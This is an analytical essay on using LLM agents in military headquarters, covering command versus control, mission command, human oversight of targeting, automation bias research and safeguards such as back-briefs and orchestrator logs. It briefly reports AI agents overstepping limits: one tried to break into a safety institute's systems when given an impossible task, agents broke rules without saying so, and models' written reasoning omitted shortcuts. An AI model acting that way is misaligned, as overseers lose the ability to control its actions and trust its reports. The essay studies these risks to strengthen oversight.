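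### Command and control as separate jobs

*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) separates command from control, which official definitions usually treat as a single activity. Command sets the intent, which is the purpose of the operation, and the starting conditions, such as roles, rules and resources. Control checks whether the operation is on track and adjusts it within the bounds that command has set. Once an operation has begun, changing roles or resources is part of control, and only a change of intent is still command.

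A commander exercises command by telling the staff to find a missile launcher before it can fire on a river crossing, using one drone flight. Sending the drone north, then turning to radio intercepts when it finds only a timber lorry, is control. The agent searching for the launcher therefore exercises control for most of its run, which classifiers and text generators never do.

The boundary between command and control is hard to maintain in practice, because control also includes interpreting the commander's intent and passing it on. An agent that turns "protect the crossing" into tasks for three other agents has to decide what protecting it involves. If it gets this wrong, it has in effect changed the intent, and only the commander may do that.

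Intent also has to cover risk. Alberts and Hayes quote the American definition, which makes this optional, and object that intent has little meaning without it. They say a commander can leave risk unstated only in a normal situation, and only if training and doctrine have already given people the right understanding. They were writing about people, but these conditions are even harder to meet with an agent that has never worked for the commander. Someone has to tell the agent whether finding the launcher is worth losing the drone or alerting the crew.

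### Who decides, who talks to whom and who knows what

Alberts and Hayes describe any way of running an operation along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction among the people involved, and the distribution of information. A person has decision rights over a type of choice if others accept that person as the authority on it, whether through law, role, habit or force of personality.

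The actual distribution of decision-making matters more than the official one. When a unit is ambushed, its commander reacts at once and informs headquarters afterwards. If the reaction departs from the plan, the commander has changed who decides what, and this is expected under most modern doctrine.

According to Richard and colleagues, agents shift all three dimensions at once, often without anyone in the organisation having decided that they should.

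When an agent chooses its sources, it gains some control over decisions because it limits what the commander considers. In the launcher search, a false note about a bridge led the agent to leave out the west bank. The commander could still order a search there, but had no reason to think of it. Classifiers miss launchers and text generators omit reports too, but officers select the material these systems work from. A human intelligence officer also limits what a commander considers by choosing what to pass on, but everyone knows who has that job, and the commander can ask what was left out.

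When an agent replaces a conversation between staff, it changes what they learn from each other. For example, a duty officer might previously have telephoned the analyst who reads the intercepts to ask about a launcher near the river. If an agent queries the database instead, the analyst never learns that anyone is looking for the launcher, and will not know to mention a suspicious transmission they have just heard but not yet entered.

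The agent's memory helps officers coming on duty by preserving context that would once have left with the previous shift. But officers who no longer have to explain the situation to their relief may not learn it as well themselves, and the reason for excluding an area may be recorded only in the agent's notes.

Alberts and Hayes consider decision rights more basic than patterns of interaction or the distribution of information, because decision rights shape who interacts with whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. With an agent, access to information can also change decision rights. If an agent is allowed to read every database and is the only participant that has done so, officers will tend to follow its advice on where to look, and it will have gained decision rights that nobody gave it.

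### The case for agents in a headquarters

The usual argument for using agents in command is speed. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes planners who expect agents to combine intelligence from many sources, model threats and run limited decision cycles in support of a commander's goals. People would stay in the loop but could issue orders faster and with more current information. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study of Denmark's options, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) likewise expect AI to integrate intelligence faster and make command less labour-intensive. Their study covers decision support in general and draws on doctrine, seven interviews and cases from Ukraine and Gaza.

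A smaller staff could also be safer, because fewer people with fewer radios should give an enemy less to find. A satellite image published with the American University article shows the electronic emissions of a brigade training in California, with its command posts in bright red. However, a staff using an agent that runs in a distant data centre needs a connection to it. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, warns that an adversary can cut or corrupt this link, and that the data centre is a large target.

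Agents might also relieve overloaded commanders. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a Ukrainian commander, Shevchenko, who requests a strike on a ravine without seeing the full data feeds. AI has reduced them to what matters at that moment, while analysts at headquarters study the rest. Commanders under fire may welcome having fewer messages to read, but this also leaves the choice of what matters to the AI.

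The argument for speed often relies on American strategist John Boyd's OODA loop, in which the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster gains an advantage. Richard and colleagues point out that the loop describes a single decision-maker and leaves out the limits of authority and the relations between levels of command. An agent that produces a new plan every ten minutes is little help to brigades that need two hours to carry out each change. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) add that commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down. Annett and Giordano fear that fast systems on both sides could react to each other and escalate beyond human control.

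Exercises have not yet shown how agents affect command. The 18th Airborne Corps held its exercises with the Maven Smart System before Palantir added agents, and Army Cyber Command's example of time saved covers only one task. A useful exercise would compare similar staffs with and without agents, measuring how quickly they issued orders, how good the orders were, and which promising options they never saw.

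### How far an agent resembles a subordinate

Many Western forces practise mission command, in which officers receive a purpose and choose the means. An earlier edition of the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* described the aim of mission command as "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The Department of War lists the revised edition's seven principles as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Like these officers, an agent receives a goal and chooses its steps, which invites comparison with a subordinate.

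Nichols, a cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, takes the comparison furthest. In his basement in Maryland, he runs dozens of agents on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do, and they keep working when he is unreachable. He wants the Pentagon to command agents as subordinates rather than "use" them as tools. He admits the project is a hobby. Nobody audits him, and a failure costs only his own money. The project suggests that agents can follow a stated purpose in a market, but not that they could do so against an enemy trying to mislead them.

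Mission command relies on shared training, because officers who learned the same doctrine don't need every instruction spelled out. A language model may have read more doctrine than any officer, but it has not served in the unit, and its success at one task is a poor guide to how it will do at another. Nichols cites tests by METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nobody would expect an officer to perform so unevenly. Nichols proposes certifying agents for one type of task at a time, as armed forces already do with units.

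Officers also understand limits that are not stated in their orders. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's paper for the Australian Army, gives the example of avoiding casualties. A current model has probably learned that limit but is more likely to miss a local one, such as a promise to village elders that no drone will fly over the market on Friday. Officers heard about the promise at a briefing, but the agent has that information only if someone recorded it in a source the agent checks. Training a model on the unit's own documents would help, but Freestone notes that an agent with more context also needs access to more sensitive data.

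A good subordinate questions an order that cannot work. This protects the commander, because Alberts and Hayes call undertaking an infeasible mission a failure of command. Agents can ask questions, but they do not reliably say when they cannot complete a task. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, a model with an impossible task tried to break into the institute's own systems. Nichols considers the ability to break rules a mark of a subordinate, since a tool cannot choose to do so. That ability is a reason to supervise agents more closely. An officer who refuses an order usually says so, but the agents in the cheating experiments often broke rules without mentioning it.

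Finally, an agent cannot be punished as a human subordinate can. Freestone argues that people are trustworthy partly because of promises, guilt and fear of exposure, none of which affects an agent. Nobody can court-martial an agent, so he would keep agents out of the rank structure. Nichols accepts the premise but concludes that the commander who fielded the agent bears the whole burden. Whether the law can place it there is a separate question. He also points out that agents running on the same model can all fail together, whereas one soldier's poor performance on a given day does not affect a thousand others. Retraining that model can also correct all of the agents.

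Freestone and Nichols agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to use agents. Freestone would restrict them to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation, and would not let them issue orders or communicate with one another. Nichols would give them real missions in intelligence and cyber operations and let them create more agents, but would not let them use lethal force. He proposes that about six officers each command a unit of these agents for a year.

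The main question is whether one officer can be accountable for thousands of tasks that no person wrote. Nichols's own plan suggests that one officer cannot do it alone, because each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer, a technical certifying officer and five noncommissioned officers who turn the intent into standards.

The mine-detector dog, one of his examples, may be a better comparison than the junior officer. The U.S. Army officially classes these dogs as a detection tool, but it gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. A dog decides where to sniff but isn't expected to understand the campaign. Its handler knows what it is good at, decides where it may go, and answers for the result.

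Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, objects to treating a model as a staff officer. Commanders learn to trust officers from their record. A record also works for a classifier, because people can check whether a vehicle it labelled a launcher was one. It is less informative about plans, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a chance correlation. Pfaff would instead judge whether the whole system of people, models and data detects changes and revises its understanding in time. That is a better test of a headquarters as a whole, but the commander still has to make immediate decisions about what a particular agent may do.

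Agents could also weaken mission command among people. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that AI gives senior commanders so much data that they must reconsider how they distribute authority. A general whose agent follows every company in real time may be tempted to direct them personally. Junior officers would then have less freedom, even if the doctrine had not changed.

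### Sound initiative or a misread order

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that coordinates the strategic, operational and tactical levels of a campaign. It turns high-level direction into guidance for each level, assigns resources, and reorders priorities without waiting for a request.

Suppose a division commander has told a software agent to keep a river crossing safe for an advance the next morning by finding any missile launchers within range. During the night, a report places a launcher 40 km further north. The agent takes two drones from the brigade at the crossing and sends them after it. As a result, the brigade cancels a reconnaissance, and one of its battalions postpones its move.

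The commander may want this if the launcher can still hit the crossing from its new position. But the agent may instead have come to treat the launcher as the purpose, and would have pursued it any distance. The brigade receives the same order in both cases, so the order alone doesn't show whether the agent has exercised control or has changed the intent and so taken over part of command. The battalion is even less able to tell, because it sees only the brigade's new order.

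Annett and Giordano use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for behaviour that nobody programmed or expected and that exceeds the commander's intent. The term conveys the danger but is imprecise in two ways. Mission command is meant to produce actions the commander did not anticipate, so an unexpected action is not necessarily a fault. Insubordination also involves understanding an order and defying it, whereas the agent may be carrying out the order as it interpreted it.

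A record of the agent's sources would not settle which reading is right, because both rest on the same report about the launcher. Annett and Giordano similarly argue that explainable AI may show which data led to a recommendation without explaining why the action was right. Asking the agent for its reasons helps a little, but its stated reasons may not be what drove its choice.

The staff can tell whether an agent has understood the order by finding a situation in which the correct reading and the misreading lead to different actions. If the launcher drives out of range of the crossing, an agent that has understood the order will return the drones, while one that has misread it will keep following. Staff can run this case on a copy of the agent before the operation, without moving any aircraft. The test catches only the misreadings the staff think of, but confusing a means with the purpose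 is common enough to test for every time.

During the operation, the agent could state with every change of priority the fact that prompted it, the purpose it serves, and what would make the agent reverse it. The last is the most useful because the staff can later check whether the agent kept to it. The headquarters could also let the agent move resources freely within one unit but require approval before it takes anything from the main effort. Seeking approval takes some time, but a human staff officer would probably have called the brigade first too.

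### Orders in ordinary language

People misread orders as well. Freestone cites the Charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where vague orders led to disaster. He argues that the underlying problem is natural language, which evolved for conversation between people who share a situation and are sometimes rivals. Unlike a programming language, it is ambiguous and depends heavily on context.

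One of his examples, from the linguist Steven Pinker, consists of three statements: Ralph is an elephant, elephants live in Africa, and elephants have tusks. Readers conclude that Ralph lives in the same Africa as other elephants but has his own tusks, although nothing in the sentences distinguishes the two cases. A programmer would have to spell out the difference.

Armed forces have long tried to prevent misunderstandings by using phonetic alphabets, having the receiver repeat a message, and writing orders in a fixed sequence such as situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, command and signal. Researchers have also tried to create a "battle management language" precise enough for machines, but according to Freestone none yet works for both people and computers. An agent therefore has to translate human language into a machine format, such as a database query or a drone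 request with fixed fields, and each translation may lose part of the intent.

Some of the argument is out of date. A current language model has no trouble with Ralph's tusks. Freestone also describes general-purpose agents as too unreliable for consumers, but Nichols reports that the best models now succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert 16 hours. Missing context is the more lasting problem. A better model may notice that it needs to ask about the village, but it cannot infer a promise if nothing it can read contains evidence of it.

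Completely formal orders would require the commander to foresee every case, which mission command is meant to avoid. Freestone also accepts that rigid formats sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. A sensible compromise is to state the purpose in ordinary language and the limits in a form that software can enforce.

Freestone also recommends the back-brief, in which the receiver restates the intent in different words instead of repeating the message. If the coordination agent had answered, "I will find the launcher and follow it wherever it goes," the division staff could have corrected it before any drone moved. A back-brief does not guarantee that the agent will do what it described, and it takes time. But it takes less time and effort than most other safeguards, and officers already know how to use it.

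### Building the intent into the system

Annett and Giordano, both at the U.S. National Defense University, propose a model of joint human and machine command called SYNTHComm, short for synthesized command and control. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that a person who approves or vetoes a particular strike enters the process far too late. They would therefore embed the commander's intent and the operational constraints in the system to govern its behaviour continuously.

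*Losing the Loop* (2026), by the same two researchers, distinguishes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, AI assembles data and makes recommendations. At the highest, it directs its own actions in complex environments, and people exercise authority mainly beforehand, through design, validation and doctrine. The level would vary with the mission and its risk. SYNTHComm also requires a human decision at set escalation thresholds, outputs people can understand, and logs they can audit. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* gives an example of how autonomy could vary: systems that gather intelligence could have more latitude, while designating a target would need immediate human approval.

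The proposal is right that people shape an agent's behaviour mostly before it acts. But it is only a framework, and others still have to do the hardest step, which is to express the intent in a form that software can follow. A single level for a whole agent would also hide differences between its functions, as a single safety category would.

A commander's intent can also change after it has been built into the agents. If the division commander decides at 04:00 to cross the river somewhere else, officers drop the old plan when they hear the news, but agents may still have the old purpose in their instructions, their notes and the tasks they have passed to other agents. Richard and colleagues warn that harm can build up before a correction reaches every copy. One remedy would be to number each version of the order and have the orchestrator block any tool call based on an old one.

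### What to put in an order to an agent

Nichols observes that armed forces already write orders that set abort criteria, acceptable risk and escalation thresholds in advance. An order to an agent can follow the same practice, with more of it written out. For the launcher search, it might look like this:

| Part | Example | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the river crossing until noon by finding the launcher that threatens it | A back-brief and a test case |
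| Acceptable risk | A late report is better than alerting the crew | A back-brief and a test case |
| Limits | No flight over the village, and no area excluded on a single source | The drone service for flights, the orchestrator for exclusions |
| Permitted tools | Five named databases, the classifier and one 30-minute drone flight | Access rights |
| Stopping conditions | Stop at 06:00, if the launcher leaves range, or if the order changes | The orchestrator for the time and version, the agent's judgement for the range |
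| Responsible officer | The duty officer by name, then the named relief from 08:00 | The watch roster |

The commander explains why the launcher needs to be found, so that the agent can recognise when finding it no longer serves that purpose. An order that said only "find the launcher" would risk the mistake that the coordination agent may have made.

The stopping conditions should allow an agent to report failure, for example with "not found, and here is where I looked", so that it has less reason to invent a result or break a rule. The order also has to cover what the agent may do if it loses its connection. Nichols wants agents to carry on when they are cut off, as good officers do, but the order can allow some tasks and not others. For example, the launcher agent could continue to search the reports it already has but leave the drone on the ground until the connection returns.

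Naming an officer as responsible for an agent helps only if that officer can stop the agent, understands its order and has time to monitor it. An officer named on 40 orders at once probably supervises none of those agents, despite being formally responsible for them all. The named officer must also change at handover, because an agent can easily keep running after a watch ends.

Nichols would have each unit keep a record of its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. He would also count the agents that other agents create and the taskings that no person wrote. These counts roughly measure how decision rights are actually distributed, which Alberts and Hayes considered more important than their official distribution. If officers had written 30 of the 400 taskings that agents issued in a week, the commander could see how much control had moved to software and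 decide whether to take some of it back.

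## Whether approving an agent's options is still human judgment

Armed forces usually answer doubts about AI in targeting by promising that a person will make the final decision. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of U.S. Central Command wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When a classifier marks a vehicle in an image, the person deciding can look at the image. An agent, by contrast, chooses the sources, discards some candidates and ranks the rest before it presents any options. The officer who approves one of these options makes a decision but may have little influence on the outcome.

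### In, on and out of the loop

Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, defines three common terms for a person's role in the process. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's authorisation for critical decisions, such as engaging a target. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human intervention, as when a surveillance drone patrols a border alone.

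The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in the process, not what that person knows or can change. An officer who studies the images for half an hour is in the loop, and so is one who clicks "approve" after three seconds. An officer on the loop may be able to stop the system but have no way to tell when to do so. In *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a targeting decision without being able to grasp the reasoning behind it.

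"Human in the loop" also refers to several jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the person prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises an action, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the model. An officer who approves an agent's request for a drone may be doing all three jobs, while also being the user who wants the launcher found.

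A single agent can fit all three terms. The launcher agent might search databases with nobody watching, run a long image analysis that the duty officer can stop, and need approval for a drone flight. An announcement of a human in the loop may refer only to the flight.

### What a supervisor needs

Richard and colleagues identify four conditions for effective supervision. The supervisor needs an accurate picture of the system, including what it is doing, what it will probably do next and where it becomes unreliable. They also need awareness of the situation, authority to intervene, and enough time to act before harm occurs. These conditions are all harder to meet when one person supervises many systems.

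Authority is the easiest condition to meet, because a commander can grant it in an order. Understanding the system accurately takes experience. An officer may learn over several weeks that a classifier confuses fuel trucks with launchers in snow, and that knowledge stays useful until someone changes the model. But an agent's memory and sources keep changing, so what the officer learns about it may be wrong two months later.

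People become less aware of a situation when they stop doing the work themselves. Richard and colleagues review research that found that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. People who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what has happened. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for the rare cases a system cannot handle as the system becomes more capable.

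Time may matter even more than experience. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles or several machines at once, the time available was consistently one of the best predictors of whether they could take over successfully. Few of these studies involved LLM agents, and none tested a military staff working with one, so applying their findings to a headquarters is an inference, though a reasonable one.

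Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that reassigns tasks whenever a unit's status changes. The workload of the officer who checks these reassignments then depends on how many the agent produces. Suppose each check takes three minutes, so the officer can do 20 an hour. If heavy fighting raises the agent's output from 15 reassignments an hour to 60, the officer can check only a third of them at the time when mistakes are most dangerous.

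An officer who approves nearly everything has in effect handed the decisions to the agent. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show that this has happened, because the rate rises both when the agent improves and when the officer stops checking. Richard and colleagues therefore advise recording which recommendations officers reject and why.

### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic argues that some agents make human judgment ineffective even with a person in the loop. Her argument mainly concerns data fusion, which combines sensor data and reports into one picture of the battlefield. It has three premises and a conclusion:

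1. LLM agents take over initiative and interpretation from people. They choose what to look for, work out what it means and decide when to ask for help.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why one target is hit and not another.
3. Human judgment must form part of the explanation of the outcome. It is not enough that a person was present or pressed the button.
4. LLM agents that carry out data fusion for lethal operations are therefore incompatible with the human judgment that current policy proposals require.

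Davidovic's objection applies to one use of agentic AI. She accepts that other military agents may be compatible with human control, and she thinks human involvement can reduce the risks of AI that only recognises objects.

### How well the premises hold

How much initiative an agent takes over depends on its permissions. Davidovic points out that an LLM may have to interpret the orchestrator's rule about when to consult a person. This is a weakness of a rule such as "ask if the evidence is doubtful". But ordinary code can hold every drone request until an officer approves it, which leaves nothing to interpret. Davidovic recommends controls that no LLM interprets, and a headquarters can use them to take back much of the initiative.

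It is harder for humans to take back interpretation, because that is the main reason for using an LLM. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent has a record in its memory of tree shade changing the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it accepts a lower confidence level in a similar place. An officer sees the agent treat two apparently identical cases differently and can't tell whether it used information the officer lacks or made a mistake.

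The claim about data fusion is strongest for targets that appear during an operation. Nobody would strike a truck unless analysis of the data had identified it as a launcher. The decision to strike an air base known for decades depends more on the aims of the campaign, and Davidovic also counts those aims as a main cause of what gets hit.

Data can be decisive for fixed targets too. On the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the U.S. air and missile campaign against Iran, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Outdated intelligence was reportedly the cause (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a press report that investigators had found the United States responsible. If the intelligence was outdated, that explains the deaths better than the reasoning of the person who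 approved the strike. Breaking Defense does not attribute the error to an agent, and old data could equally have misled a staff without AI.

The claim about explanation is the most disputable. Davidovic is referring to the factors people would mention first if asked why a strike happened. But a person's judgment can explain an outcome to varying degrees. Suppose officers receive 100 options from an agent and reject 20 because the evidence is thin. Their judgment helps explain why the other 80 went ahead, even though the agent assembled the evidence. If they would have approved all 100 regardless of what the options contained, their judgment explains almost nothing. Whether approval counts as judgment is therefore partly a question for experiments, and the answer may vary between headquarters.

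The answer also depends on why people want human judgment. Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. Suppose 10% of an agent's options are wrong and alert officers catch half of the errors, so 5% of all options are wrong but approved. A better agent is wrong only 2% of the time, but the officers have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its errors, so 1.8% of all options are wrong but approved. The process is safer with the better agent, even though the officers contribute much less. That would satisfy someone who wants human judgment only for safety, but not someone who wants a person to answer for each strike.

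### Objections about where the judgment lies

One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent, and that several policy processes already accept control before deployment. She replies that judgment can be too far from an outcome to explain it. An agent creates its own sub-goals and revises them using its memory, so it may do something that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains. Her reply is convincing for an agent with a broad goal, but if engineers have limited an agent to comparing two named sensors along one road for one night, their choices still explain most of its behaviour.

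Another objection is that people could monitor the agent in real time. Davidovic takes this seriously but thinks no person could follow so much processing, so the monitor would need to be another AI agent. The person watching the monitor would then judge whether the agents were working properly rather than whether a truck is a launcher. She leaves open whether that could be enough. Her reply is stronger for the agent's interpretations than for its actions, because simple software can detect and block a second drone flight but can't detect that the agent has misread a patrol report.

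Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the most common defence, that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that confirms the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but mainly because the officer withheld the video. A military officer who approves a strike based on evidence selected by an agent is in a similar position to the prosecutor.

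Another objection to the analogy is that the police officer is human, so this kind of filtering also happens without AI. Prosecutors have always depended on what the police give them, and commanders on what their staffs give them. If decision-makers don't exercise judgment when others filter what they see, then commanders weren't exercising it long before AI.

Davidovic's argument suggests that an agent's omissions differ from a human analyst's. When an analyst leaves out a report, the analyst's judgment helps explain the omission, so human judgment has only moved to another person. If an agent leaves it out, there may be no person whose judgment explains the omission. This difference matters for responsibility, because a commander can hold the analyst to account but not the agent. It matters less for safety, where the comparison depends on which of them omits important reports more often.

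Human filtering is also less uniform. Five analysts with different habits may argue about a doubtful sighting that five copies of one agent might all discard. Scherrenburg notes that every digital system simplifies reality, and asks whether an AI tool or people running their own searches should decide what to filter out. He recommends a diverse and well-informed oversight team. Such a team helps only if its members can search the original material, because if they all read the same agent's summary, they are all judging the same selection.

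Davidovic shows that a final signature is not enough to ensure human judgment, but she does not show that every agent used for data fusion makes such judgment impossible. Her conclusion applies to an officer who sees three options and has no access to what the agent discarded. It is much weaker for an officer who can go back to the evidence, has time to do so and sometimes rejects the agent's options.

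### Minutes per target in Operation Epic Fury

Published figures from the war with Iran give some idea of the time available for human judgment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at "13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the start of the operation to 28 February. Stanley's figure is consistent with the Pentagon's announcement on 8 April, 39 days after the start, that forces had struck more than 13,000 targets.

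One person approving every target around the clock for all 38 days would have had 4.2 minutes for each. The pace was faster at the beginning. CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System.

| Period | Targets struck | Time per target for one approver |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Less than 1.5 minutes |
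| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 3.1 minutes |
| All 38 days | About 13,000 | About 4.2 minutes |

No single person approved all the targets, so these are not the times anyone actually spent. With ten approvers on duty at all times, each would have had 42 minutes per target. Checking each target for half an hour would take 6,500 hours, which eight officers on duty at all times could do in 38 days, although the first day would have needed about 21. The public figures don't include the number of approvers or the time they took, so the number of targets alone doesn't show whether approvals were hasty or careful.

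An average also doesn't show the hardest cases. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the targets emerged during the operation, LatestLY reported. That is about one every 14 minutes, and they probably came in bursts. Staff could have checked many of the other targets in advance. The calculation also leaves out the time officers spent examining targets they rejected.

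Official accounts of the speed of targeting are hard to interpret. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that AI had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that synchronising targeting had gone from weeks to hours. Officers may have gained time to think if the seconds refer to finding and matching data, but they had almost none if the seconds cover the whole process, including approval.

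These figures concern Maven, not an autonomous agent. According to Klare, officials described Maven as a data-fusion and decision-support programme. An agent would create many more decisions to review. If it took 50 steps for each target, 13,000 targets would involve 650,000 steps, or one every five seconds. The eight officers could spend half an hour on each final option or about 40 seconds on each step, but not both.

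### Experiments on automation bias

People may have enough time and still use it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it deserves trust.

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can be deadly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The system's tracking and identification failed, and the usual practice was to leave it on its automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian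 in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

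People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that a participant would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the differences are modest, and the figures measure reliance rather than mistakes, since changing an answer is sometimes correct.

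Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

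The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Although the cadets were more resistant to bad advice than the public, they were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

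This is encouraging evidence that training can help, but not proof. Cadets differ from the public in more than their training, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also not experienced officers in combat.

The bigger problem is that the task resembled checking a classifier. Participants could see the aircraft and compare it with a guide, but an officer who approves an agent's option may see only the evidence the agent selected. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when the system raises no alarm. The unnoticed exclusion of the west bank in the launcher search was a failure of this kind.

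Checking an agent also takes more effort. An operator can open an image in seconds, but may need half an hour to work out why an agent chose one report over another. This extra effort makes people less likely to correct the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

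Experts who care about the result may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task. A targeting officer has a strong reason to be careful, so results from online workers may overstate the bias among officers.

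But a targeting officer keeps approving options for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after repeatedly approving an agent's requests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that users can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan says.

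Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them, approvals from tired supervisors may teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries. This remains a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for lost skills is self-reported. Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authorisation for actions in a plan already under way.

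### Ways to make approval count

The most direct response to Davidovic's prosecutor example is to show officers which options the agent rejected and which sources it used, since a rejected option may give them a reason to disagree. Asking the agent to explain its choice instead gives them reasons to agree. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

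A model's written reasoning can leave out shortcuts the model took, as Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). The list of sources and rejected options should therefore come from the orchestrator's log, not from the agent's own account. An agent may discard hundreds of items, and if it also chooses which ones to show, it filters the evidence again. A fixed rule is safer, such as always showing the next two candidates, every area excluded from the search and every conclusion that depends on a single source. In the launcher search, that rule would have put the west bank on the officer's screen.

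Officers can also record their own view before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already read. The duty officer might mark the three most likely hiding places on a map, then compare them with the agent's. This protects independent judgment better than a list of rejected options, but it takes longer and requires the officer to know the area. It suits a few important decisions a day better than many small ones.

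Requiring human approval only for consequential actions leaves people more attention for those actions. Scherrenburg would base the threshold for delegating a decision on its impact when it is made. A fixed list of important actions is not enough, because moving a drone may be trivial at noon but critical an hour later, when it is the only aircraft watching a river crossing.

Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one, the problem named in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Suppose one agent may add vehicles to a shared list without approval, and another may prepare a strike plan for every vehicle on the list. Adding a vehicle looks like clerical work, but it triggers strike planning. Whoever writes the approval rule therefore has to consider what other systems will do with an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an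 agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, which makes such combinations easier to see. Reviewing changes together is useful only if the agent can still undo all of them.

Limiting the pace is the only one of these remedies that directly gives officers more time. A headquarters could cap the number of options that agents submit each hour at the number its staff can check, while still letting agents search at full speed. But a launcher may escape while the option targeting it awaits review, and if the agent decides which options go first, it gains influence over what officers see. Adding approvers avoids some of these problems. In the Epic Fury calculation, eight officers on duty, a small number for a campaign of that size, were enough to allow an average of half an hour per target. Finding eight who know the area, understand the system and are still alert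 in the fifth week would be harder. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

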